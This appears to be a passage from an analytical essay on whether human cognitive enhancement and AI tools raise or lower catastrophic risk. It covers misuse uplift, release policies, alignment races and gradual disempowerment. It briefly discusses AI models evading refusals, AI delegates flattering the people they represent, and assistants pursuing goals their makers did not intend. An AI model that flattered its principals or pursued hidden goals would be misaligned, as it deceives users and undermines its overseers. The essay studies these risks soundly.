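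A company also can't use a fixed baseline to judge whether withholding its own model would do any good. If people can download an equally helpful model from someone else, withholding it may change very little. Anthropic revised its policy in 2026 partly for this reason. It had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now argues that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", and that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

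If five companies release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that the other four had already made the danger available, and nobody takes responsibility for the total. So a company needs to report both its model's absolute risk and how much the model adds to the risk from everyone else's. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report Anthropic published in August, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises the company for giving both.

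The right measure also depends on the danger. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends first describing explicitly how harm might happen, then deriving the measure from that. A trial with novices is a reasonable way to study whether more people could do something terrible, but a poor way to study a criminal gang that already knows how to break into companies and uses AI to attack fifty of them instead of five.

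Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) tries to estimate uplift in real cases of misuse from the speed, scale and depth of what people did. The company thinks AI's help with all the stages of a cyberattack is more worrying than its ability to write attack code in bulk, because it lets attackers do more with fewer resources. WDBO (2026) notes that the cases also include attempts to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. Such cases show what people want from the tools, which trials can't, but they have no control group, so Anthropic has to guess what a hacker would have managed without Claude. They also include only the misuse that Anthropic detected.

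### More power for small groups

Biology and hacking may be early examples of something more general. In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity* (2008), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that raising people's cognitive abilities without improving their morals could be disastrous:

1. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science and its applications.
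2. Scientific progress makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build, which puts them within reach of small groups and deranged individuals.
3. A few people will always be willing to use such weapons, and a few are enough.
4. So faster progress increases the risk of catastrophe unless people's moral character improves a great deal as well.

Persson and Savulescu had drugs, implants and genetic changes in mind, but the argument applies equally to search engines and AI models, since it depends only on knowledge growing and spreading faster. They thought effective moral enhancement was possible in principle but probably distant. They counted this as a reason against cognitive enhancement, but acknowledged that there were also reasons for it and didn't try to decide which were stronger.

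The third step does most of the work, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose that one in every million people who could carry out a catastrophic attack would do so in a given year, independently of the others:

| People able to carry it out | Chance of at least one attack per year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | Over 99.9% |

The danger in this example grows only because more people become capable of an attack, not because anyone becomes worse. If the number of capable people rises from a thousand to a million, keeping the annual risk at 0.1% requires the share of willing attackers to fall to one in a billion. This is also a problem for the remedy Persson and Savulescu prefer. A treatment that made the average person much kinder would barely help unless it reached the very worst people, who are the least likely to volunteer for it.

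In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen, a physicist who has also worked on AI, raises a similar worry about technology. He asks whether anyone will ever discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple method by which a small group with ordinary education and resources could do catastrophic damage to humanity. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain weapons that could kill nearly everyone. It failed, but Nielsen thinks developing such weapons is probably far easier today.

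Some people hope that brain-computer interfaces and other forms of intelligence augmentation will protect humanity from a rogue AI. Nielsen grants that they might, but warns that they could also create new opportunities for misuse. He thinks the amount of power a technology confers matters more than whether that power goes to a machine or to its user.

No recipe for ruin is known today, and Nielsen doesn't argue in detail that one exists. He believes one will probably be discovered if science continues under present institutions. He suggests that physicists and chemists find this more plausible than economists do because they have a better feel for what is hidden in the physical world. That's a reason to take their intuitions seriously, but it isn't much evidence. It's awkward to ask for stronger evidence, because describing a convincing recipe would help bring about the catastrophe.

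One reply is that defenders gain too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects the systems that could help an attacker to be among the best tools for defending against attacks. Amodei runs Anthropic and so has an interest in this being true, but it's plausible, especially for software. When a defender finds a software flaw first, one update can protect everyone who installs it, whereas a new vaccine has to be tested and manufactured, and people have to agree to take it.

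Nielsen accepts that defences can determine whether a method is ruinous. The danger depends on conditions such as whether people are already immune to a pathogen, and on the order in which technologies arrive. A missile shield is worth more if it is built before anyone has missiles. But he thinks there may be "dominant" recipes that no defence could stop. To answer him, optimists need to show that defences are improving fast enough to offset the growing number of people who could attempt an attack. If ten times as many people can attempt one, defenders have to cut the share of attacks that get through to a tenth of what it was to keep the risk the same.

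In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen agrees with Persson and Savulescu that doing harm is easier than doing good, but draws almost the opposite conclusion, that extra brainpower should help more with big benefits than with big harms, because the benefits depend more on difficult ideas. Healing a patient takes a surgeon's knowledge, for example, while anyone with a knife can injure one.

Benson-Tilsen's argument is right about harms that are already easy, such as arson, which don't require higher intelligence. But the harms in the companies' thresholds are difficult, and lack of ability is one of the main things preventing them. Most novices in the laboratory trial couldn't complete even the three core tasks, so extra ability could matter a great deal to someone attempting similar work in order to cause harm. For the argument to cover these harms, it would need evidence that would-be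 attackers lack motivation or materials rather than skill.

Another reply is that enhancement would improve people's morals. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), the philosopher John Harris argues that reasoning and education are among the best remedies for prejudice and false beliefs, so cognitive enhancement is already partly moral enhancement. Benson-Tilsen similarly points out that judgement and wisdom are difficult cognitive tasks, and that even values depend on understanding.

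Both are probably right about many ordinary wrongs, which people commit through carelessness or because they believe something false about their neighbours. But the most dangerous people might not improve. Some of Aum Shinrikyo's members were university-trained scientists who helped make the nerve gas that the cult released in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Harris's reply defeats the argument only if greater ability makes the willingness to commit mass murder rarer at least as fast as it makes the means more common. Persson and Savulescu would have to show that it doesn't, and a few examples of intelligent murderers aren't enough to show that.

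Developers can build tools to refuse dangerous requests, which gives tools one safety advantage over brains. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who could make ten independent attempts against Astra would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer, so OpenAI also watches for patterns across conversations and applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts. These safeguards don't work on a model that people can download and modify, or on a person whose own intelligence has increased.

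### Who gets the strongest tools?

If the danger grows with the number of capable people, an obvious response is to limit the most powerful tools to a few trusted people. That creates the danger that worried Vinge, a "rather sinister elite" of augmented people. He thought evolution has left people inclined to treat competition as deadly, even though losers in the modern world can copy the winners' methods and join their businesses. A mind built from scratch, he thought, might be much more benign. His worry about people doesn't depend on that comparison, which looks weaker now because developers train AI models largely on human writing and so don't really start from scratch.

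Benson-Tilsen argues, by contrast, that augmentation reduces danger if everyone can get it. Societies usually work by having a strong moral majority restrain the few who break its rules. If only a small group has a powerful technology, rule-breakers may capture it, or the group itself may start breaking rules once nobody can stop it. If everyone has it, the majority becomes better at restraining rule-breakers. His argument depends on wide access, a condition that is hard to meet for anything as expensive as a brain implant or a large team of AI agents.

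His argument is much stronger for some threats than for others. A clique that wants to rule a country needs millions of people to obey it for years, and those people can organise against it, more effectively if they have good tools too. Someone who wants to release a pathogen needs to succeed only once, and the majority can't reverse the release afterwards. Wide access therefore seems to reduce the risk of extreme concentration of power while increasing the risk of catastrophic misuse, so any release policy has to trade one risk against the other.

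AI companies tried several approaches to this trade-off in 2026. In the spring, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a select few companies, while OpenAI offered thousands of developers a model adapted for cyber defence, Neowin reports. In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, its first model at that level. The model went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers, planning to extend them to more defenders later. Even this short delay annoyed users, and TechRadar reports that Sam Altman apologised and promised broader access soon. On 30 November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security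 measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

Astra's restrictions don't seem to create the kind of elite Vinge feared, because ordinary customers got nearly everything else the model could do. Those customers also benefit when a tester uses the restricted features to find a flaw in their browser and the maker fixes it. Giving defenders a head start is a sensible use of unequal access, as long as it ends before attackers get a similar model from somewhere else. Pausing general release is closer to what Vinge feared, because the people left out lose the model's help with everything, including science, business and politics. A pause of a few weeks would probably matter little, but one of several years could give whoever had access a lead that nobody else could close.

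Developers' own staff always get access first. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate the work of top research teams, all developers make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with full access couldn't use it to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require restrictions on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". But Anthropic doesn't promise to meet all of its industry recommendations on its own.

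Outsiders also have little say in who gets access. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) that the company had put Astra through its standard testing process with the US government, but declined to explain the process. Benson-Tilsen's majority can't do much to restrain a privileged group without knowing who is in the group, who picked them, or when their advantage is supposed to end.

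## Would more capable humans lower or raise the risk from AI?

People's abilities affect whether they can keep advanced AI under control, as well as how they might misuse it. Some of the writers who worry most about control think today's researchers aren't capable enough to do this, and would like to make people smarter before anyone builds a superintelligence. Others fear that smarter people would build one sooner.

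### Halting AI first

Yudkowsky and Soares want the world to stop developing advanced AI and use the time to enhance human intelligence. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on their book's website, they write that alignment looks solvable, but that researchers' feeling that they have solved it is not yet strong evidence that they have. Alchemists, too, mistakenly thought they were learning to make gold. In most fields experiments eventually expose such mistakes, but a mistake with a superintelligence might kill everyone who could learn from it. They hope that people a step or two beyond Einstein would notice when they were rationalising, and would stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't.

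Judgement of this kind could matter more than having lots of ideas. Suppose researchers propose 100 alignment schemes, of which 5 would work. They approve 80% of the working schemes and 20% of the faulty ones, which means 4 that work and 19 that don't. An approved scheme has a 17% chance of working. If the researchers produce ten times as many schemes of the same quality, the chance is still 17%. If they instead approve only 1% of the faulty schemes, and still approve 80% of the working ones, it rises to 81%.

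The halt matters because without one, alignment is in a race with AI development. Here are some more invented numbers, counted from when augmentation starts to have an effect:

| Situation | Years to solve alignment | Years to build dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30 | 10 |
| Augmentation doubles the speed of both | 15 | 5 |
| Augmentation makes alignment 4 times as fast and AI 1.2 times | 7.5 | 8.3 |
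| Halt, no augmentation | 30 | Depends on the halt |
| Halt, and augmentation doubles the speed of alignment | 15 | Depends on the halt |

If augmentation doubles the speed of both alignment research and AI development, alignment still loses the race, only sooner. To win without a halt, alignment has to speed up more than three times as much as AI does. With a halt, any gain is useful because it shortens how long the halt must last. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that augmentation can't run alongside an AI race. They think a large number of enhanced researchers might need years or decades to solve alignment. They are also unsure that enhancement would work at all, and want people to look for other solutions.

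The plan depends on politics at least as much as on biology. Unless someone finds a method that works on adults, the halt has to last until enhanced children have grown up and done the research. Governments that could keep such an agreement for 40 years would already have removed most of the immediate danger.

### Problems that allow one attempt

Benson-Tilsen gives a longer list of reasons in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, after admitting that he partly defers to Yudkowsky. One builds on his claim that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. People who merely want a powerful AI can keep trying, because everyone survives a failed attempt, but people who want a safe superintelligence may have to get it right the first time. They can't substitute experiments for thinking, so he expects greater intelligence to help them more.

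If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, a careful group that makes one attempt succeeds 20% of the time and a careless group that makes up to ten succeeds 89% of the time. Doubling the chance per attempt raises these figures to 40% and 99%, so the careful group gains far more. But the careless group also finishes sooner, after an average of 2.5 attempts instead of 5, which could matter more in a race.

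Benson-Tilsen also expects enhancement to weaken the motive for building AI. If millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing, people would have less reason to risk building a machine that might do it. This would remove one of the better public arguments for AI, but the commercial argument would remain, because companies would still prefer a machine that costs less than a genius and can work around the clock.

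He thinks smarter leaders of AI companies would be more likely to see that they were building something lethal, and that leaders would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who were plainly cleverer and better informed. He grants that very intelligent people can talk themselves into false beliefs. Another problem is that several heads of AI companies already say publicly that AI could be catastrophic, and they keep building it partly because they expect their rivals to. Greater intelligence wouldn't remove that incentive unless it helped the rivals reach an agreement.

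### The reversal test

His shortest argument comes from Bostrom and Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006). They noticed that many people who think raising human intelligence would be bad also think lowering it would be bad. This implies that the present level is better than any nearby level, which would be quite a coincidence. People who hold both views should explain why the present level is best, and if they can't, they may just be biased towards the status quo.

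Bostrom and Ord were asking whether safe enhancement would have good consequences overall. Benson-Tilsen applies the test to AI risk alone, and the argument then goes roughly like this:

1. Making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk from AI.
2. Human intelligence could have many different levels, and only a few of them can be safer than the levels just above and below.
3. Nobody has given a good reason to think the present level is one of those few.
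4. So making people somewhat more intelligent would probably reduce the risk.

Benson-Tilsen calls this a proof, then adds that it isn't really one. The first premise is much less obvious for AI risk than for human welfare. A slightly less intelligent species might never have invented computers. Now that computers exist, less intelligent people would make slower progress on both AI and alignment, and it isn't clear which delay would matter more. Someone who thinks slower progress is safer can reject the first premise without being biased towards the present.

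In 2013, Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, leaned toward the view that intelligence amplification would hurt the chances of "Friendly AI", MIRI's term for advanced AI that reliably benefits people. He expected any powerful method to spread widely and speed up science and the economy in general, and he thought, unhappily, that slower growth would probably improve the chances of making AI friendly. Limiting the method to Friendly AI researchers would avoid the problem, but he thought it would be very hard to keep secret. He imagined one exception, a treatment with a 10% risk of cancer, which perhaps only the most dedicated would take.

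Muehlhauser also considered the possibility that Friendly AI requires a team with IQs above 200, while people with IQs of 130 to 170 could build an unfriendly AI by trial and error. He doubted this and thought the second group could solve the Friendly AI problem in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right questions and weren't in a race. If they failed, he would blame a lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he wasn't confident that these keep improving with IQ above about 140. This uncertainty is a serious problem for enhancement programmes that select for IQ, because the careful researchers in the example above need those skills.

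Bostrom and Ord discuss several ways to answer their test. One is the idea behind Algernon's law, that evolution has already found the best level of a trait, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. But evolution didn't select people for their ability to manage AI.

Another answer is that the change itself would be disruptive, even if the new level were better. The United States might be right to keep its old units of measurement for this reason. Bostrom and Ord reply that the disruption from enhancement happens once, while the benefits are permanent. They also imagine a poison in the water supply that lowers everyone's intelligence, and a gene therapy that exactly makes up for it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, which will leave people cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Nobody would add more poison to prevent this, so the higher level must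 be better.

Neither reply is conclusive for AI. If the disruption lets someone build an uncontrollable superintelligence, the harm is permanent too, even if the disruption is temporary. People would refuse to poison the water because brain damage is bad in many ways, so their refusal is weak evidence about how brain damage would affect AI risk.

Bostrom and Ord note that the reversal test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain an optimum somewhere in the middle. The test therefore supports a gain of 5 IQ points more strongly than the gain of seven standard deviations that Benson-Tilsen would like. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they overlooked a way to meet its burden of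 proof.

### Speeding up the wrong research

Benson-Tilsen wrote *HIA and X-risk part 2* to find the best reasons for thinking he is wrong. He doesn't believe all of them, but says some give him real pause.

He divides research on making AI more capable into "Red" and "Blue", with many cases in between. Red research scales up ideas that already work, using huge amounts of money and computing power. Blue research looks for new ideas and may need little more than an ordinary computer. Red research is more likely to set off an intelligence explosion at any given moment, while Blue research brings advanced AI closer in the long run. Enhancement would speed up Blue research more, because Blue research depends more on difficult ideas. Blue research is also harder to regulate, because inspectors can't find a theory the way they can find a data centre.

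Alignment depends on difficult ideas too, but Benson-Tilsen suggests several reasons why it might gain less than capabilities research:

- Capabilities researchers can test an idea on existing systems, while many of the most important alignment problems may appear only in systems that nobody has built yet.
- A new training method often works with many existing designs, so one advance leads to others. Progress in alignment often consists of learning why a type of solution can't work.
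- Capabilities researchers can divide up their work more easily. Alignment researchers have to understand most of the known obstacles before they can contribute.
- Alignment takes more patience, humility and caution, which IQ tests don't measure.

Enhanced people might also add to the risk by joining AI companies, which can offer them money, status and interesting puzzles, and are concentrated and rich enough to recruit them systematically. Benson-Tilsen observes that many talented people already go into AI despite well-publicised warnings. If enhanced people formed a close community, they might share blind spots, and everyone else might trust them too much.

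Regulators would probably gain less than AI researchers. Passing a law takes explanation, negotiation and time for people to absorb bad news, and most of the people involved would be adults already too old for enhancement to help. AI researchers might then outpace the officials meant to restrain them, much as film pirates outpaced the authorities. A bitter political fight over enhancement could also distract governments from AI.

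A commenter on the essay raises a more basic doubt, that intelligence may not do much to help people see which problems are important. By the commenter's rough estimate, millions of people have an IQ above 145, and almost none of them are trying to reduce AI risk. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since a brilliant cancer researcher may have good reasons to keep working on cancer. But it suggests that making a million more brilliant people wouldn't automatically produce many alignment researchers.

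Benson-Tilsen's general reply to these worries is that if society directs its cleverest people into dangerous work, that is already a major source of risk, and fixing it will also take brainpower. He's probably right that it will take brainpower, but a society that enhances people before fixing this problem would send the first enhanced generation into the same dangerous work. On balance, the case for enhancement seems good during an enforced halt but doubtful without one.

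### Would anyone be right to trust them?

Enhanced researchers would have great influence over what happened next, even during a halt. Millidge (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, imagines producing them on an industrial scale. At a very rough $100,000 per child, a trillion dollars would pay for 10 million children a year, about as many as are born in China. Society would come to depend on them, so they would have to share its values. Millidge points out that humans are often selfish, that they can plot and deceive, and that power tends to corrupt them. He thinks that aligning them would be harder than aligning AI, because developers have much more control over a machine:

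| Task | With an AI model | With an enhanced human |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring thoughts | Developers can read its written reasoning and probe its internal states | Brain scanners pick up only crude signals, and the person notices them |
| Undoing a mistake | Developers can restore an earlier version | Nobody can restore an earlier brain |
| Running experiments | Developers can train many versions | Each result takes about 20 years |
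| Repeating a success | Developers can make exact copies | Even clones would turn out differently |

Millidge concludes that if people can't align AI even with all these advantages, they have no hope of aligning enhanced humans. If one in ten enhanced humans turned out to be plotting a takeover, nobody could simply delete or retrain them.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans come "pre-aligned". Modestly enhanced people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else, whereas an AI may be very different inside even if it sounds human. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply to Millidge, argues more generally that if small changes to a mind usually make only small changes to its values, and most people's values are fairly good, then somewhat enhanced people should have fairly good values too.

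This seems to be the right answer for moderate enhancement. Parents can't read their children's minds or restore them from a backup, but most children still grow up unwilling to kill anyone. People need less control over a mind when they have good reason to expect it to turn out well. Millidge replies that human values are mostly cultural, and that language models have already learned them from text. The models do understand human morality well, but a skilled con artist can understand it too without acting on it. The values also have to guide a model's behaviour when nobody is checking, and the controls in the table exist partly because developers can't yet be sure that they do.

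The reply gets weaker as the changes get larger. A person with 30 extra IQ points would resemble many people who already exist, but there is no record of how people seven standard deviations above average behave. Brain emulation would be an even larger change. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* warns that it would mean building a mind from scratch, with many details filled in by whatever happened to work, whereas the other methods start with a working human brain.

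Millidge counts exact copying as an advantage, but it can also be a danger. Suppose any new mind, human or AI, has a 5% chance of terrible values. Among 1,000 enhanced people whose values developed independently, about 50 would be dangerous, and it's practically impossible that more than half would be. With 1,000 copies of one AI, there's a 95% chance that none are dangerous and a 5% chance that all are. The humans are safer if a takeover requires a majority, since the other 950 can stop the 50, but the AI is safer if one bad individual can release a pathogen. Enhanced people's values might not develop independently, though, if they all had similar genes and went to the same few schools.

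*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* adds that biological change would be slow enough for people to think about each step, that enhanced people would grow up in many families and countries instead of belonging to one company, and that they would need the same air and food as everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares still recommend safeguards: enhancing intelligence slowly, choosing visibly altruistic people, and giving them well-designed institutions to work in. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* suggests offering free cognitive enhancement to people who also accept moral enhancement, though somebody would have to decide what counts as a moral improvement.

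### Do these arguments apply to tools?

Most of these arguments are about enhancing brains, and some change a great deal when the augmentation is a search engine or an AI assistant.

Ordinary tools, such as a mechanic's manual, avoid the trust objection almost completely because they give no reason to worry that their user's values will change. An AI assistant does raise the objection, because it may have been trained to please its user or may pursue a goal its makers didn't intend. If a researcher relies on it for ideas about alignment, both the researcher and the AI have to be trustworthy.

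The reversal test is weaker for tools. It's far from clear that AI risk would rise if every AI company lost its coding assistants tomorrow. Safety researchers would lose theirs too, but assistants seem to be speeding up AI development considerably, so losing them would leave more time for safety work. Tools also have no stable present level for people to be biased towards, since they improve every few months.

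Tools can help much sooner than children with enhanced brains could, which avoids the worst problem with brain enhancement, its need for a 40-year halt in AI development. But nearly everyone gets access to them, and AI companies get the best ones first, so the tools also immediately help the people building dangerous AI.

Enhanced brains and AI tools also speed up different kinds of work. Enhanced brains would help most where people are short of difficult ideas. So far, AI tools have done much of their work on code, experiments and searches, which in Benson-Tilsen's terms favours Red research. That is at least the kind of research that governments can find and regulate. AI could also speed up a lot of regulators' routine work, such as comparing drafts of a law or checking a company's safety reports. Tools can help officials this year, whereas enhancement would mostly help people about two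 generations from now. But tools can't do much to shorten the time politicians need to come to terms with a frightening problem.

AI supplied important new ideas in the mathematical proofs of 2026, so the division between legwork and ideas is less useful than it was. But a computer could check those proofs, and researchers had written a scoring rule for the safety problem on which Anthropic's agents did so well. AI helps less reliably where nobody can tell a good idea from a bad one, as in parts of alignment. In the example with the 100 schemes, a tool that only produces more schemes leaves the chance that an approved one works at 17%. A tool that helps people reject faulty schemes could do as much good as a cleverer researcher.

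### Building the protective tools first

If tools can both raise and reduce the risk from AI, people can try to speed up the development of those that reduce it, a policy called differential development. Its supporters try to change the order in which particular abilities arrive. This doesn't require stopping AI progress as a whole, though some supporters would like to do that too.

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a small change in timing could matter. If an AI model will be able to help someone design a dangerous virus in 12 months, and a system for catching suspicious DNA orders will be ready in 14, finishing the system three months sooner would put it in place before the model arrives. Forethought thinks people could often speed up tools that the market neglects by a few months, and sometimes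 by years. They could collect training data, design tests that developers can aim for, or persuade AI companies to give useful projects more computing power. One group can do much of this alone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually takes agreement. Forethought suggests that about 30% of the people working on existential risk should already be doing this work.

Forecasting tools are among the more practical proposals. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes one that turns a vague question about the future into precise ones, looks up how often similar things have happened, and estimates a probability. Forethought says AI systems are already comparable to strong human forecasters. These systems can improve because their forecasts can eventually be checked against events. But the most important questions about AI have few precedents, so a good record on elections and prices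 may not carry over to them. Forethought also proposes a tool that would simulate hundreds of ways a decision might play out. This would help people think of possibilities, but they would have to wait until 2030 to check a scenario about that year.

Better forecasts won't stop a race if each company expects its rivals to continue. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes using AI negotiators. Each side would explain its interests to an AI delegate, and a neutral AI mediator would receive confidential information from every side and look for a deal they could all accept. Another system could inspect sensitive records and report only whether someone had broken an agreement. If this worked, rival governments could check one another's data centres without learning one another's secrets. Tools might then help bring about the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want,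 which would give slower forms of augmentation time to work.

Forethought admits that nobody can yet make these systems secure enough for high-stakes use, and that delegates might flatter the people they represent instead of serving their interests. So some tools for managing AI risk depend on progress in alignment. This dependence is only partly circular, because testing a narrow inspector on thousands of planted violations is much easier than testing a superintelligence. Negotiators might also help companies fix prices or help a small group plan a coup, and a rich government could buy better forecasts than everyone else. Forethought thinks the benefits probably outweigh these dangers if developers choose carefully what to build, but it isn't sure which designs are safest.

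Automated safety research has the largest potential benefit and is the hardest to separate from the danger. A model that can do alignment research can usually do capabilities research too, so which advances first depends largely on how much computing power a company gives to each. Forethought hopes that giving safety research enough computing power early enough could determine whether alignment succeeds. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to fail, because an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best humans would already be dangerous, and nobody could check its solution. The disagreement is probably about how much of alignment people can divide into pieces they can check. Where they can, as with finding security flaws or planted errors, it makes sense to automate the work as fast as possible.

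### Losing the ability to check

Even good protective tools could leave people less able to notice when the tools are wrong. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* summarises an argument by Subramanyam Sahoo (2026) that this kind of loss reinforces itself. People delegate more to AI because it is more efficient than they are. Their own abilities then weaken, which makes it harder for them to resist or take the work back. "Gradual disempowerment" is the loss of human control through many small steps like these rather than a sudden takeover.

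The experiments with pupils and programmers give this only limited support, since they didn't follow experts over years. Even a small loss could matter in alignment. By the same arithmetic as before, if reviewers who used to approve 20% of faulty schemes come to approve 30%, the chance that an approved scheme works falls from 17% to 12%. The reviewers might not notice, since they would be reading more schemes than before and agreeing with the AI about most of them.

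Brain-level enhancement has an advantage over tools, because an enhanced person who stops using a tool can still reason well, while people who rely on tools have to practise to keep that ability. A laboratory could have its researchers judge some safety arguments before seeing the AI's opinion. It could also plant errors in a sample of AI-written arguments every few months and record how many the researchers catch without help. If that number kept falling, the laboratory would have a good reason to slow down, even if its AI reviewer was still finding every error.
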